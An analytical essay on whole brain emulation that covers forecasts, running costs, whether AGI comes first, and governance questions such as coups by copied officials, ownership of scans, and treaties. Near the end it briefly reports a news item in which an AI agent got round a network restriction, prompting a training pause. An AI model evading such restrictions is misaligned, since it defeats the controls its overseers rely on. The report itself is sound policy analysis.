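*What are memories made of* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including some who specialise in how brains store memories. About 70 percent agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in its pattern of connections and the strengths of its synapses. But they did not agree on which specific features matter, or at what scale. The median respondent thought there was about a 40 percent chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to create an emulation.

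Long-term learning is the hardest part to emulate, because a scan of dead tissue cannot show how synapses change. Experiments on neurons grown in dishes might reveal the rules for those changes, but the memo's author does not know how many experiments an emulation would require. A million might not be enough, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, more than the lowest estimate for scanning a human brain.

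Sceptics also note that researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and still cannot emulate the animal. Schons replies in Asimov Press that worms are unusually hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. The best recordings of freely moving worms therefore cover less than a third of their neurons. This explanation is reasonable, but it implies that a wiring diagram is not enough. The evidence justifies serious doubt about emulation, but nobody has found a physical law that rules it out.

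### Forecasts of when it might arrive

The dates in Sandberg's 2014 model depend largely on ranges he chose. He assumed that serious work on scanning would start within 30 years and then take ten more, give or take ten. He gave neuroscience a wider range because nobody can tell how long such an open-ended problem will take. He also assumed that a project could spend between $1 million and $1 billion on computers, which would keep getting cheaper until progress levelled off.

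In the runs of Sandberg's simulation that produced an emulation, the median arrival date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, with only 2.4 percent before 2040. In 20 percent of all runs, computers never became powerful enough, so emulation arrived by 2064 in only about 40 percent of the total. When Sandberg used different data on computer prices, the median date was earlier, at 2059, but 51 percent of runs never produced an emulation. He assumed throughout that scientists could eventually solve the neuroscience.

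Since then, computing has advanced further than biology. Renting 20,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $350 million, well within Sandberg's largest budget. If the memo's estimate of computing needs is right, a well-funded project could already afford to run an emulation. But the European Union's Human Brain Project, which Sandberg listed among the efforts already under way, ended in 2023 without emulating a brain, and researchers completed the wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain only in 2024.

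The neuroscientists in the memory survey expected emulation later than Sandberg did. Their median dates were about 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, conducted in February and March 2025. It asked about "digital minds", a broader category than emulations that covers any computer system that can have conscious experiences. The median respondent put the chance that a digital mind would exist at 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100. The median estimate of the chance that the first would be a machine learning system was 50 percent, compared with 15 percent for a brain simulation, even though respondents thought brain simulations were more likely to be capable of consciousness in principle.

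The 15 percent is only the chance that a brain simulation comes first, not the chance that emulations will ever exist. Caviola and Saad also acknowledge that their sample probably contained too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The seven professional forecasters gave a median chance of 15 percent for a digital mind by 2040, compared with 50 percent among the AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 4.5 percent chance of a digital mind by 2025, but nobody can say whether one existed by then because there is no accepted test for consciousness.

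Schons's 2026 estimates are specifically about emulation and are based on technology trends and dozens of conversations with experts. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal such as a fruit fly within three to eight years if someone invests about $100 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey he led, similarly suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade.

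If that succeeds, Schons expects the first mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 years for the human, which would put a human emulation as late as the 2090s. The McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, reports that researchers expect even a map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years, while Schons thinks five would be enough.

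In Schons's estimates, engineers would build the first human emulation by combining data from many brains, so it would be a generic human brain without any particular person's memories or personality. A government that wanted a million copies of a trusted general would have to wait even longer. Little time has passed since Schons made these estimates, but the memo, which came out later, still lists a worm model that cannot learn as the most advanced simulation of a whole animal.

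### Whether AGI will come first

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, which would be a decade or more before the late 2040s. Caviola and Saad defined AGI as an AI system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Their median respondent gave a 27.5 percent chance that a digital mind of any kind would arrive before AGI. The chance for a conscious emulation must be lower, since most respondents expected the first digital mind to be something else.

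More money might not bring emulation before AGI. Emulation research receives perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, so a $1 billion investment would be 10 to 50 times its annual budget. But such a small field could not spend that money well until it had hired and trained many more people, which would take years. The memo predicts that such an investment would achieve almost nothing useful if AGI is less than five years away. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation would help make AI safe, but he writes in Asimov Press that he is now less sure of this because AI is developing so fast.

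Emulation would be more likely to matter if governments halted further AI development. The memo considers a halt that begins when AI is already good enough to help engineers build an emulation in twelve months. If the halt had a 1 in 12 chance of collapsing each month, it would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting the full twelve months. If the monthly chance of collapse were 2 percent, it would have a 78 percent chance of lasting. The author thinks there is only about a 10 percent chance that world politics would permit a halt, even if emulations were useful for safety.

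### What an emulation would cost to run

The memo estimates that running an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour (20,000 H100-equivalents at $2 an hour each). At normal human speed, that is 200 times the cost of a skilled professional at $200 an hour. If the emulation ran at five times human speed for the same hourly cost, each hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, or 40 times the professional's rate.

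The number of chips is uncertain too. With 10,000 chips running at five times human speed, an hour of work would cost $4,000, and with 40,000 chips at normal speed it would cost $80,000. The central figure of 20,000 chips already depends on engineers being able to delete many of the brain's weakest synapses without spoiling the emulation. Nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation.

The simulation's speed is limited by how long the chips have to finish each step, which is 20 microseconds at five times normal speed but only 10 at ten times. Each of the 20,000 chips would hold about 4.3 million neurons and take about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times normal speed, that would leave about 9 microseconds for updating synapses and passing signals between chips. At ten times, the step would end before the chips had finished updating the neurons.

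Adding chips would increase the emulation's speed up to a point. With 40,000 chips, each would have half as many neurons to update, so the emulation might run at ten times normal speed. But it would then cost twice as much per hour and do twice as much work in that hour, so the cost of a given amount of work would not change.

Emulations would find it harder to compete with AI than with human workers. The memo compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word document. A leading AI model would produce about 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that companies charge for), at a cost of 3 to 9 cents. If an emulation needed three hours of its own time, the same document would cost between $24,000 and $120,000, roughly a million times as much. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the emulation might write a better document and many models generate a lot of hidden reasoning before they answer. But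 even if the AI needed a hundred times as many tokens, the emulation would still cost about ten thousand times as much.

There are also reasons to expect AI to stay ahead. Evolution could build brains only from living cells, and much of a brain's activity has nothing to do with office work. A faithful emulation would have to reproduce that activity, whereas AI developers can leave it out. If AI does stay ahead, emulations would be worth their cost only when someone needed a particular person or insisted on a human mind.

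### Distillation and cheaper chips

Engineers might cut the cost by distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. If this cut the hardware needed by a factor of 1,000, an emulation would need about 20 chips and cost $40 an hour, less than the human professional. It would need only slightly more hardware than one copy of a leading AI model, which runs on 8 to 16 chips according to the memo. The cost argument against emulation would then be much weaker, although the AI might still be faster or better at the work.

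Imitating a few seconds of someone's behaviour would probably be much easier than imitating how their beliefs and memories develop over years. To learn how they develop, the smaller network might need examples from an emulation that had lived for years. At $40,000 an hour, a year of emulated life would cost about $350 million at normal speed, or $70 million at five times that speed. A large AI company could afford ten such years, especially as it could then copy the result freely. But according to the memo, the copies probably wouldn't stay faithful for long.

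Cheaper chips would also help. If emulation arrives in 2048, in line with Schons's estimate, chip prices will have had 22 years to fall. The table assumes that an emulation still needs 20,000 H100-equivalents.

| Price of computing halves every | Cost of running one emulation for an hour in 2048 | Cost of an hour's work at five times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $20 | $4 |
| 3 years | $250 | $50 |
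| 4 years | $880 | $180 |
| 5 years | $1,900 | $380 |

If computing prices halve at least every four years, emulations running at five times human speed would be cheaper than today's professionals by the time they arrive. Costs may fall more slowly if memory does not get cheaper as fast as arithmetic. So the claim that emulations would cost too much to compete with people is strong for 2026 but weak for the period when forecasters expect them. The claim that they would cost too much to compete with AI is stronger in that period, because cheaper chips would make AI cheaper by the same factor.

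### Whether a late arrival would be a safe one

Even if the sceptics are right about all this, emulation could still be unsafe. The memo covers only whether emulations could reduce risk while people are first developing AGI and superintelligence. By design, it excludes their moral status, their role in the longer term and any further harm they might cause during or after that transition. Someone could therefore accept all its estimates and still think that emulation would be catastrophic ten years later.

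AGI would probably also bring emulation forward. The memo's author thinks superintelligent AI could remove most of the obstacles apart from slow physical work:

| Stage | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months |
| Emulating a mouse and checking its behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months |

These ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. The author calls six months very optimistic, thinks the work could easily take more than a year, and elsewhere suggests several years. If AI capable of this arrived in 2034, a human emulation could follow in 2036, more than a decade before Schons's date. The sceptic's claims that emulation is decades away and that AGI will come first are therefore hard to reconcile, because the forecast of decades assumes that no such AI will help. Someone would still have to be willing to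 spend about $10 billion on an emulation, and Schons doubts that AI could speed up the laboratory work that much.

A late arrival would reduce emulation's risks of war and takeover more than its other risks. A state with AGI would already have cheap, copyable workers and perhaps obedient robot soldiers, so emulations would add little to its power. If AGI had already killed everyone, emulation could do no further harm.

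Cheaper AI would give less protection against dangers that come from wanting a human mind. People who hoped to escape death would not care that an AI could do their jobs for less money, so they might still upload themselves and die in the process. At $350 million a year for each emulation, only the very rich could afford this, but a thousandfold fall in cost would make it $350,000. A dictator might become an emulation to rule forever, which a loyal AI could not do for him. Owners could also mistreat conscious emulations that they kept for research or company.

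Waiting could increase some of these dangers, because more chips would be available when emulation arrived. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to imagine that the first digital mind was a machine learning system built by 2040. The median respondent expected digital minds to have as much total capacity for wellbeing and suffering as a thousand humans within one year, and as a billion humans within five. Several thought the first digital mind could multiply quickly because the computers would already exist. Emulations would multiply more slowly unless engineers made them much smaller, but they could use the same surplus of computers. Harm from the research itself also doesn't depend on when whole emulations arrive, because partial ones would come long before them, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues.

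The probability that emulation arrives and the harm it would do if it did are separate quantities, and a forecast of the first is not an estimate of the second. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that emulation arrives before AGI and a 58 percent chance that it arrives afterwards. Suppose also that it carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe if it comes before AGI, but only 1 percent if it comes after. The total risk is then

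0.02 × 10% + 0.58 × 1% = 0.78%

Halving both chances of arrival would halve this total, but emulation would be just as dangerous if it came. With these invented numbers, about three quarters of the risk comes from emulation arriving after AGI, because a late arrival is 29 times as likely as an early one, though only a tenth as dangerous.

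## How politics before uploading could decide the outcome

The danger of mind uploading may depend less on the technology than on who holds power when it arrives. With the same emulation software, one government might let foreign inspectors watch a few hundred emulated scientists at work, while another might fill its secret police with copies of one obedient officer.

Eth and colleagues came close to this view in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (2013), whose abstract 80,000 Hours reprints. They thought the hardest things to predict were whether engineers could build tiny probes that record neurons inside a living brain and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. Of the four resulting scenarios, they thought the most likely was one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. They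 made this informed guess before the current race to build AI.

The claim fits some dangers much better than others. Wars, takeovers and the mistreatment of emulations all require someone with power to make a choice. But if emulations are not conscious, a peaceful and well-meaning democracy could kill its whole population by uploading everyone. Leaks to AI developers fall in between, since funders can choose which research to pay for but not what it will reveal.

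80,000 Hours expects engineers to emulate simple animals such as worms before they can emulate humans, so governments would probably have some warning. They could use that time to settle how rival states deal with each other, who owns scans and computers, whom a ruler may copy, and what rights an emulation has.

### Rivalry between states

If a state can see how many emulations a rival is running and believes the rival's promises about them, it has less reason to attack before they multiply. Verification and trust both take time to establish. The first agreement limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles took two and a half years to negotiate, from November 1969 to May 1972. Emulated staff running at five times human speed would live through more than twelve years in that time. If negotiations start after the first emulation is running, the balance of power may shift before they finish.

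An existing agreement on AI would help, because emulations would run on the same chips. States that already counted each other's AI chips would have inspectors, shared definitions and practice at handling complaints. But the agreement would have to cover emulation, because a treaty that limited only AI training would leave a state free to fill its data centres with emulations.

Friendly relations make war less likely, but even allies may race to develop a technology if the country in the lead refuses to share it. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 the US Congress cut off nearly all nuclear cooperation with Britain. Although nobody expected the two countries to fight, Britain then built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

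### Private ownership of scans and computers

"The moment you permit your brain to be scanned you've lost control," Nigel Seel writes in a passage Prisco quotes. Whether he is right depends partly on property law, and the nearest precedents are not encouraging. In 1976 doctors in California removed John Moore's spleen, and researchers later patented a line of cells grown from it. The state's supreme court ruled in 1990 that Moore did not own the cells, but that his doctor should have disclosed his own financial interest in them. A company that scanned a donated brain might similarly argue that it owned the scan.

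Data can also outlast the company that promised to protect it. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, it held data on about 15 million customers, and a court let it sell the data with the rest of the business. The buyer was a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, but a drug company had won an earlier round of bidding. If an uploading company failed, its creditors might want to sell the scans to whoever could make the most money from them.

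Owning the computers matters even more than owning the scans, because whoever controls the chips can pause, reset or delete the emulations on them. Unlike a human employee, an unhappy emulation could quit only if it had a right to move its file elsewhere and another data centre agreed to run it. Governments could create such a right, just as many require phone companies to let customers keep their numbers when they switch, but it would help little if one company owned most of the suitable data centres.

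Private ownership could still be safer than government ownership, because ten companies in five countries would find it harder to seize power together than one ministry would alone. But governments might not leave the technology in private hands. In 1946 Congress made the federal government the sole owner of fissile material in the United States, and private companies could not own it until 1964.

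### Who pays for brain mapping

Most of the people paying to map brains want something other than emulation, so the people who end up with emulation may never have planned for it. A prominent recent proposal appears in *Science: A New Golden Age*, a July report to the President by the White House science adviser (Kratsios, 2026). According to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*, the report recommends a "moonshot infrastructure" to map the connections in mammalian brains. Industry and universities would work together to get more practical use from such maps, on the model of the Human Genome Project, which made DNA sequencing a routine product. The stated benefits are medical, with depression, addiction and autism as examples.

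This is only a recommendation, and Congress would have to provide the money. Kratsios and Vought (2026) set research priorities for the 2028 budget in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, a memo to government agencies from the same day. They give brain research a modest place, naming neuroscience as one of several fields within the biological sciences, and they want physics, computer science and engineering to receive a larger share of federal research money. Their six national missions are AI, quantum computing, fusion, space, robotics and semiconductors.

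Some neuroscientists told The Transmitter they worried that a large mapping project would take money from basic research, which had already suffered federal cuts. Jeff Lichtman, a pioneer of brain mapping at Harvard, said companies had begun to speed up the work but that the field would never have existed if everyone had been in it to get rich.

The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding* lists four priorities for the next decade of the BRAIN Initiative, a US federal research programme: integrating its databases, informing treatments for particular brain circuits, understanding human neuroscience and advancing "NeuroAI", which deliberately links neuroscience with AI. That link is close to what critics of emulation research fear. Flourish is pursuing a similar aim with private money.

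Public money can come with conditions. The leaders of the Human Genome Project agreed in 1996 to release DNA sequences within a day, which made it harder for any company to own the genome. Funders could require the same prompt release for maps of mouse brains, but they couldn't reasonably require it for a human scan detailed enough to run on a computer, because anyone with enough computing power could then copy the person.

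### Governments that could copy loyal officials

A coup usually needs many people to obey illegal orders, and any of them might refuse. Suppose a ruler needs 20 commanders, each has an independent 20 percent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop the plan. The plan succeeds 0.8^20 of the time, or about 1 percent. If all 20 are uploaded copies of one officer and make the same decision, the plan succeeds 80 percent of the time, and testing the officer beforehand could raise that chance.

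A partial limit on copying might not be enough. If copies held 10 of the 20 posts, the plan would succeed about 9 percent of the time, and if they held 19, it would succeed 64 percent of the time. A useful law would therefore have to keep copies of one person to a small share of any chain of command and cover police, judges and the operators of military robots as well as generals.

A parliament could pass such a law before emulations exist, when no one would lose a job or an army because of it. It would have a second chance just after they appear, when they would still be too expensive to staff a police force. A dictator would have no reason to accept the limit at either time. This is a good reason to think the type of government matters, since cheap copies could make a dictatorship permanent as well as help an elected government run its tax office.

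Even so, the difference between democracies and dictatorships may not last. Elected leaders have used wars and emergencies to suspend ordinary limits on their power, and a rival's emulated army would give them a convincing reason to do so again. A safeguard that depended on one legislature would be weaker than one that also gave courts, regional governments and foreign inspectors some control over the computers that run emulations.

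### The legal status of emulations

An owner can delete an emulation for refusing an illegal order if the law treats it as property, but if the law treats it as a person, deleting it may be murder and forcing it to work may be slavery. Companies are a middle case, since the law lets them own property, sign contracts and go to court but usually not vote.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* discusses whether an emulation is bound by a contract that the original person signed. A volunteer might agree before the scan that the emulation will work on a certain project, but the emulation might later see no value in the work. It is unclear whether the emulation must continue, or whether researchers may shut it down if it stops. The answer depends on whether the law treats the volunteer and the emulation as the same person.

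Existing constitutions leave similar gaps. An American president can win only two elections and must be at least 35 years old. If a copy of a president who has already won twice counts as the same person, the term limit bars it from winning again. If it counts as a new person, the age requirement might bar it for 35 years, unless a court decided that its age included the years it remembers from before it was copied.

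Voting would be a more serious problem. If every copy could vote, whoever owned the most chips could win elections. Even paused copies might count as citizens, and a million identical ones could be stored as a single file. For a 3-petabyte emulation, that file would cost about $60,000 a month to store at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte. A country could avoid this problem by giving each original person one vote to share among their copies. Each copy would then have a smaller share of the vote as the copies multiplied, even if their experiences had made them very different people.

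Full rights would protect emulations but could also make a takeover easier, particularly if they included an unlimited right to copy oneself. Governments could protect every emulation from torture, forced labour and deletion but require a licence for each new copy.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI, though legislators did not have emulations in mind. A court might decide that a copied human is not AI, but anyone who owned an emulation would have a good reason to argue that it is. Research on such questions is recent. According to *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude’s constitution*, Lucius Caviola has launched Cambridge Digital Minds, an initiative on the ethics and governance of digital minds.

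### Earlier attempts to control a technology

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling nuclear weapons to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. International inspection survived in a weaker form in the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. Whoever led in emulation would face the same dispute over who should give up an advantage first, which is a reason to negotiate before anyone has one.

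Nearly every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The United States had made agreement easier by renouncing such weapons in 1969, partly because they added little to its nuclear arsenal. But the treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system. The convention has made biological weapons so shameful that no government openly claims to have them, but it provides no way to verify that none does. A ban on emulation that lacked inspections would have the same weakness, and breaking it would be more tempting.

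Scientists led the third attempt. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. About 150 people met the next year at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the laboratories it funded, then relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. Emulation research is about as small today as recombinant DNA research was then. But Asilomar worked before recombinant DNA had much commercial value, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Emulation already has private investors, and its military uses are central to the danger.

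After Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, dozens of countries passed laws against creating cloned babies, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005. The United States never passed a federal ban. No one has credibly shown that a cloned human has been born, but the laws may be only part of the reason. Cloning often produces dead or sick animals, and a clone of a general would take as long to raise as any other child, whereas an emulation of the general could start work at once.

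| | Baruch Plan | Biological Weapons Convention | Asilomar | Cloning bans | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a cheat could gain | A nuclear arsenal | Little, for a nuclear power | A lead in research | Very little | A large, obedient workforce |
| How easily others could catch a cheat | Fairly easily at mines and plants | With difficulty | Fairly easily in funded laboratories | With difficulty before a birth | Easily for large data centres, but not for the programs inside |
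| Who could already do it | One state | Many states | A small group of laboratories | Nobody reliably | Nobody |

Emulation would be as tempting as nuclear weapons, though nobody has it yet. A ban would be easier to verify than one on biological weapons because emulation needs large data centres, but that advantage would shrink if engineers learned to run emulations on far fewer chips.

### Open or secret development

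Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software, but only because they lean towards thinking that owners can secure their computers.

The trade-off is between many users who can restrain each other and one user whom nobody can restrain. Suppose that any group with emulations has a 2 percent chance of trying to seize power. If only one secret project has them and nobody can stop it, the risk is 2 percent. If publication gives them to 20 groups, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one will try. But if computers are secure and the other groups stop 99 percent of attempts, the risk is only about 0.4 percent. If computers are insecure and the other groups stop only 80 percent, the risk is about 8 percent. With these numbers, publication is safer only if the other groups can stop more than 95 percent of attempts.

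Publishing emulation software is less risky at first, while emulations are expensive to run. If each needs 20,000 chips, only governments and large companies could use the software. But nobody can withdraw it later, when chips are cheaper and smaller groups can run it.

Supporters of secrecy can argue that it keeps dangerous knowledge from AI developers as well as reckless governments. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expresses doubt that a project could stay secret long enough. Even if one did, rivals who suspected it existed would have to guess at its progress and might prepare for the worst. Outside scientists also couldn't check its claims that the emulations were faithful and well treated.

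An emulation project could publish its security software and accuracy tests while keeping human scans private. Open Knowledge Foundation's *Understanding the BCI stack* (2026) describes a July panel on brain-computer interfaces, where two panellists from companies that make them argued for a similar approach, with some layers of the technology more open than others. The hardest choice for an emulation project would be whether to publish the rules for long-term learning, because outside scientists would need them to check an emulation, but AI developers might want them for their own use.

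Experience with other technologies gives little confidence that good security will come first. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a review of security for brain technologies, warns that developers of emerging technologies have tended to neglect security until after significant harm, as with the early internet, internet-connected household devices, and recent AI systems. If emulation follows this pattern, the software could become public while computers are still insecure, which is when Eckersley and Sandberg think openness may be most dangerous.

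### Choosing the first person

*Uploading Brain into Computer* compares choosing the first person to upload with choosing a god. It advises against a popular vote and looks instead at how institutions chose the first American astronauts, the donors to the Human Genome Project and the first patients to receive animal organs.

The paper recommends volunteers aged 21 to 65 from many countries. They should be compassionate, happy, averse to conflict and not very interested in power. They should also be good at finding new problems, which the paper considers harder to program than solving known ones. It would exclude people with serious brain injuries, dementia, certain psychiatric diagnoses or convictions for violent crime. It would also exclude the research team and their close relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer.

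Selection would begin with worldwide advertising and questionnaires made tedious to put off people with only a passing interest. The best candidates would then live with the researchers for as long as the project allowed, so the researchers could see how they normally behaved. The paper's final preference is to upload several AI safety researchers at once, so that a single rogue emulation would do less harm. It also favors doing this early, while a shortage of computing power still limits what emulations can do.

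These are sensible precautions, but the paper assumes the volunteer will survive and proposes lifelong care afterwards. Present scanning methods would kill them. In most countries, scanning a healthy 40-year-old would probably count as homicide or assisted suicide. The first person who could legally be scanned might be someone who was dying or had just died, and who might fail the medical requirements. Laws on assisted dying could therefore affect who is chosen more than any questionnaire.

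The tests might also miss the applicants it matters most to reject. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants would abuse great power, and the tests reject 90 percent of them and 20 percent of the others. A randomly chosen applicant who passes has less than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. But if dangerous applicants learn what the selectors want to hear and the tests reject only 40 percent of them, that chance rises to about 4 percent. Excluding everyone with certain diagnoses would help little, since most people who have them are not dangerous and many people who abuse power have no diagnosis.

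Character in ordinary life may also be a poor guide to how someone would behave after being uploaded. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* points out that an uploaded person would be very powerful and cut off from the rest of humanity, and that this power could corrupt them even if the copy had no errors.

*Uploading Brain into Computer* calls for humanity to decide together whom to upload first, but no institution has the authority to make that decision on humanity's behalf. A defence ministry that paid for the first emulation would probably look for loyalty and useful skills. Who makes the choice may therefore matter as much as the criteria. If the first human emulation combines data from many brains, as Schons expects, there may at first be no single person to choose.

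### Why a halt to AI would make emulation more important

While AI keeps improving, emulations face competitors that are cheaper and probably more capable. Halting AI development would remove much of that competition. It could also free some of the chips companies had bought for AI training and give governments a reason to look for other ways to get more intelligent workers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* therefore argues that the case for investing in emulation is strongest in a world where governments have recognised the danger of AI and stopped its development.

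In that world, spending money on emulation now would help only if it allowed engineers to finish before the halt collapsed. The memo has a simple formula for the size of this benefit. Let *h* be the monthly rate at which the halt tends to collapse, so that its chance of lasting *T* months is e^(−*hT*), where e is about 2.718. Suppose that earlier spending lets engineers finish in *T* months instead of *T* + Δ. The spending makes a difference only if the halt collapses between those two dates, and the chance of that is

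e^(−*hT*) − e^(−*h*(*T* + Δ)) ≈ *h*Δe^(−*hT*)

The benefit is small if *h* is very low, because the halt will probably last long enough anyway, or very high, because the halt will probably collapse before engineers can finish in either case. It is greatest when *h* = 1/*T*, meaning the halt lasts on average as long as the work takes. The formula then gives a maximum of Δ/(e*T*). With the memo's values of 12 months for *T* and 0.3 months for Δ, this is 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent.

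| Average length of the halt | Chance that finishing 0.3 months sooner makes the difference |
|---|---|
| 100 months | 0.27% |
| 50 months | 0.47% |
| 12 months | 0.91% |
| 5 months | 0.53% |
| 2 months | 0.03% |

The figure of 0.3 months is the expected effect of a $100 million investment. If AGI is ten years away, the author assumes that the whole field will spend about $600 million before then and that its work will save two months afterwards. An investment of $100 million is about 15 percent of that total, so it would save about 0.3 months.

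Because *h* is unlikely to have exactly the best value, the author uses 0.3 percent instead of 0.9. The chance that emulations are useful and governments agree to a halt is also only about 1 percent. If having emulations in time would then cut existential risk by ten percentage points, the investment reduces the risk by 0.01 × 0.003 × 0.10, or three in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save about 24,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $4,000 each. This would be cheap if the investment did no harm, but the author estimates that it would also bring AGI forward by about a day. The author concludes that such investments are probably not cost-effective, though a $10 million one might be, because the first few million dollars save the most time.

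The formula depends on the halt starting when AI is good enough to help engineers build an emulation within a year, but not so advanced that it has made emulation irrelevant. If governments stopped AI earlier and the work took 20 years, the maximum benefit from saving 0.3 months would fall to about 0.05 percent. A much larger programme that saved six months and finished in twelve could make up to a 15 percent difference (the approximate formula gives 18 percent, but it is accurate only for small savings).

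The chance of a real halt collapsing might also change over time. If a treaty expired on a fixed date, finishing emulation a week earlier could be decisive or make no difference. Emulation could itself weaken the halt if states disagreed about whether it counted as AI, or if they used emulated researchers to prepare for the halt's end.

### AI restraint and US-China talks in October 2026

No such halt is in force. In June, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) praised the President for removing his predecessor's AI policies and for an order meant to protect AI companies from differing state laws. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round a network restriction, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses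 internet curbs*. That was one company's decision, and it plans to resume once it has better safeguards. Later that month, the President and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 25 September) reports that the two countries will set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular discussions, with the next due by November. These talks could eventually support the inspections that an agreement on emulation would need, but neither country has agreed to stop or slow its AI development.

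Even an ambitious deal might fall well short of a halt. Rodriguez and Cox introduce a podcast about how the two countries could agree to slow down. In that slowdown, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. AI would already be doing most of the work that emulations might otherwise have done.
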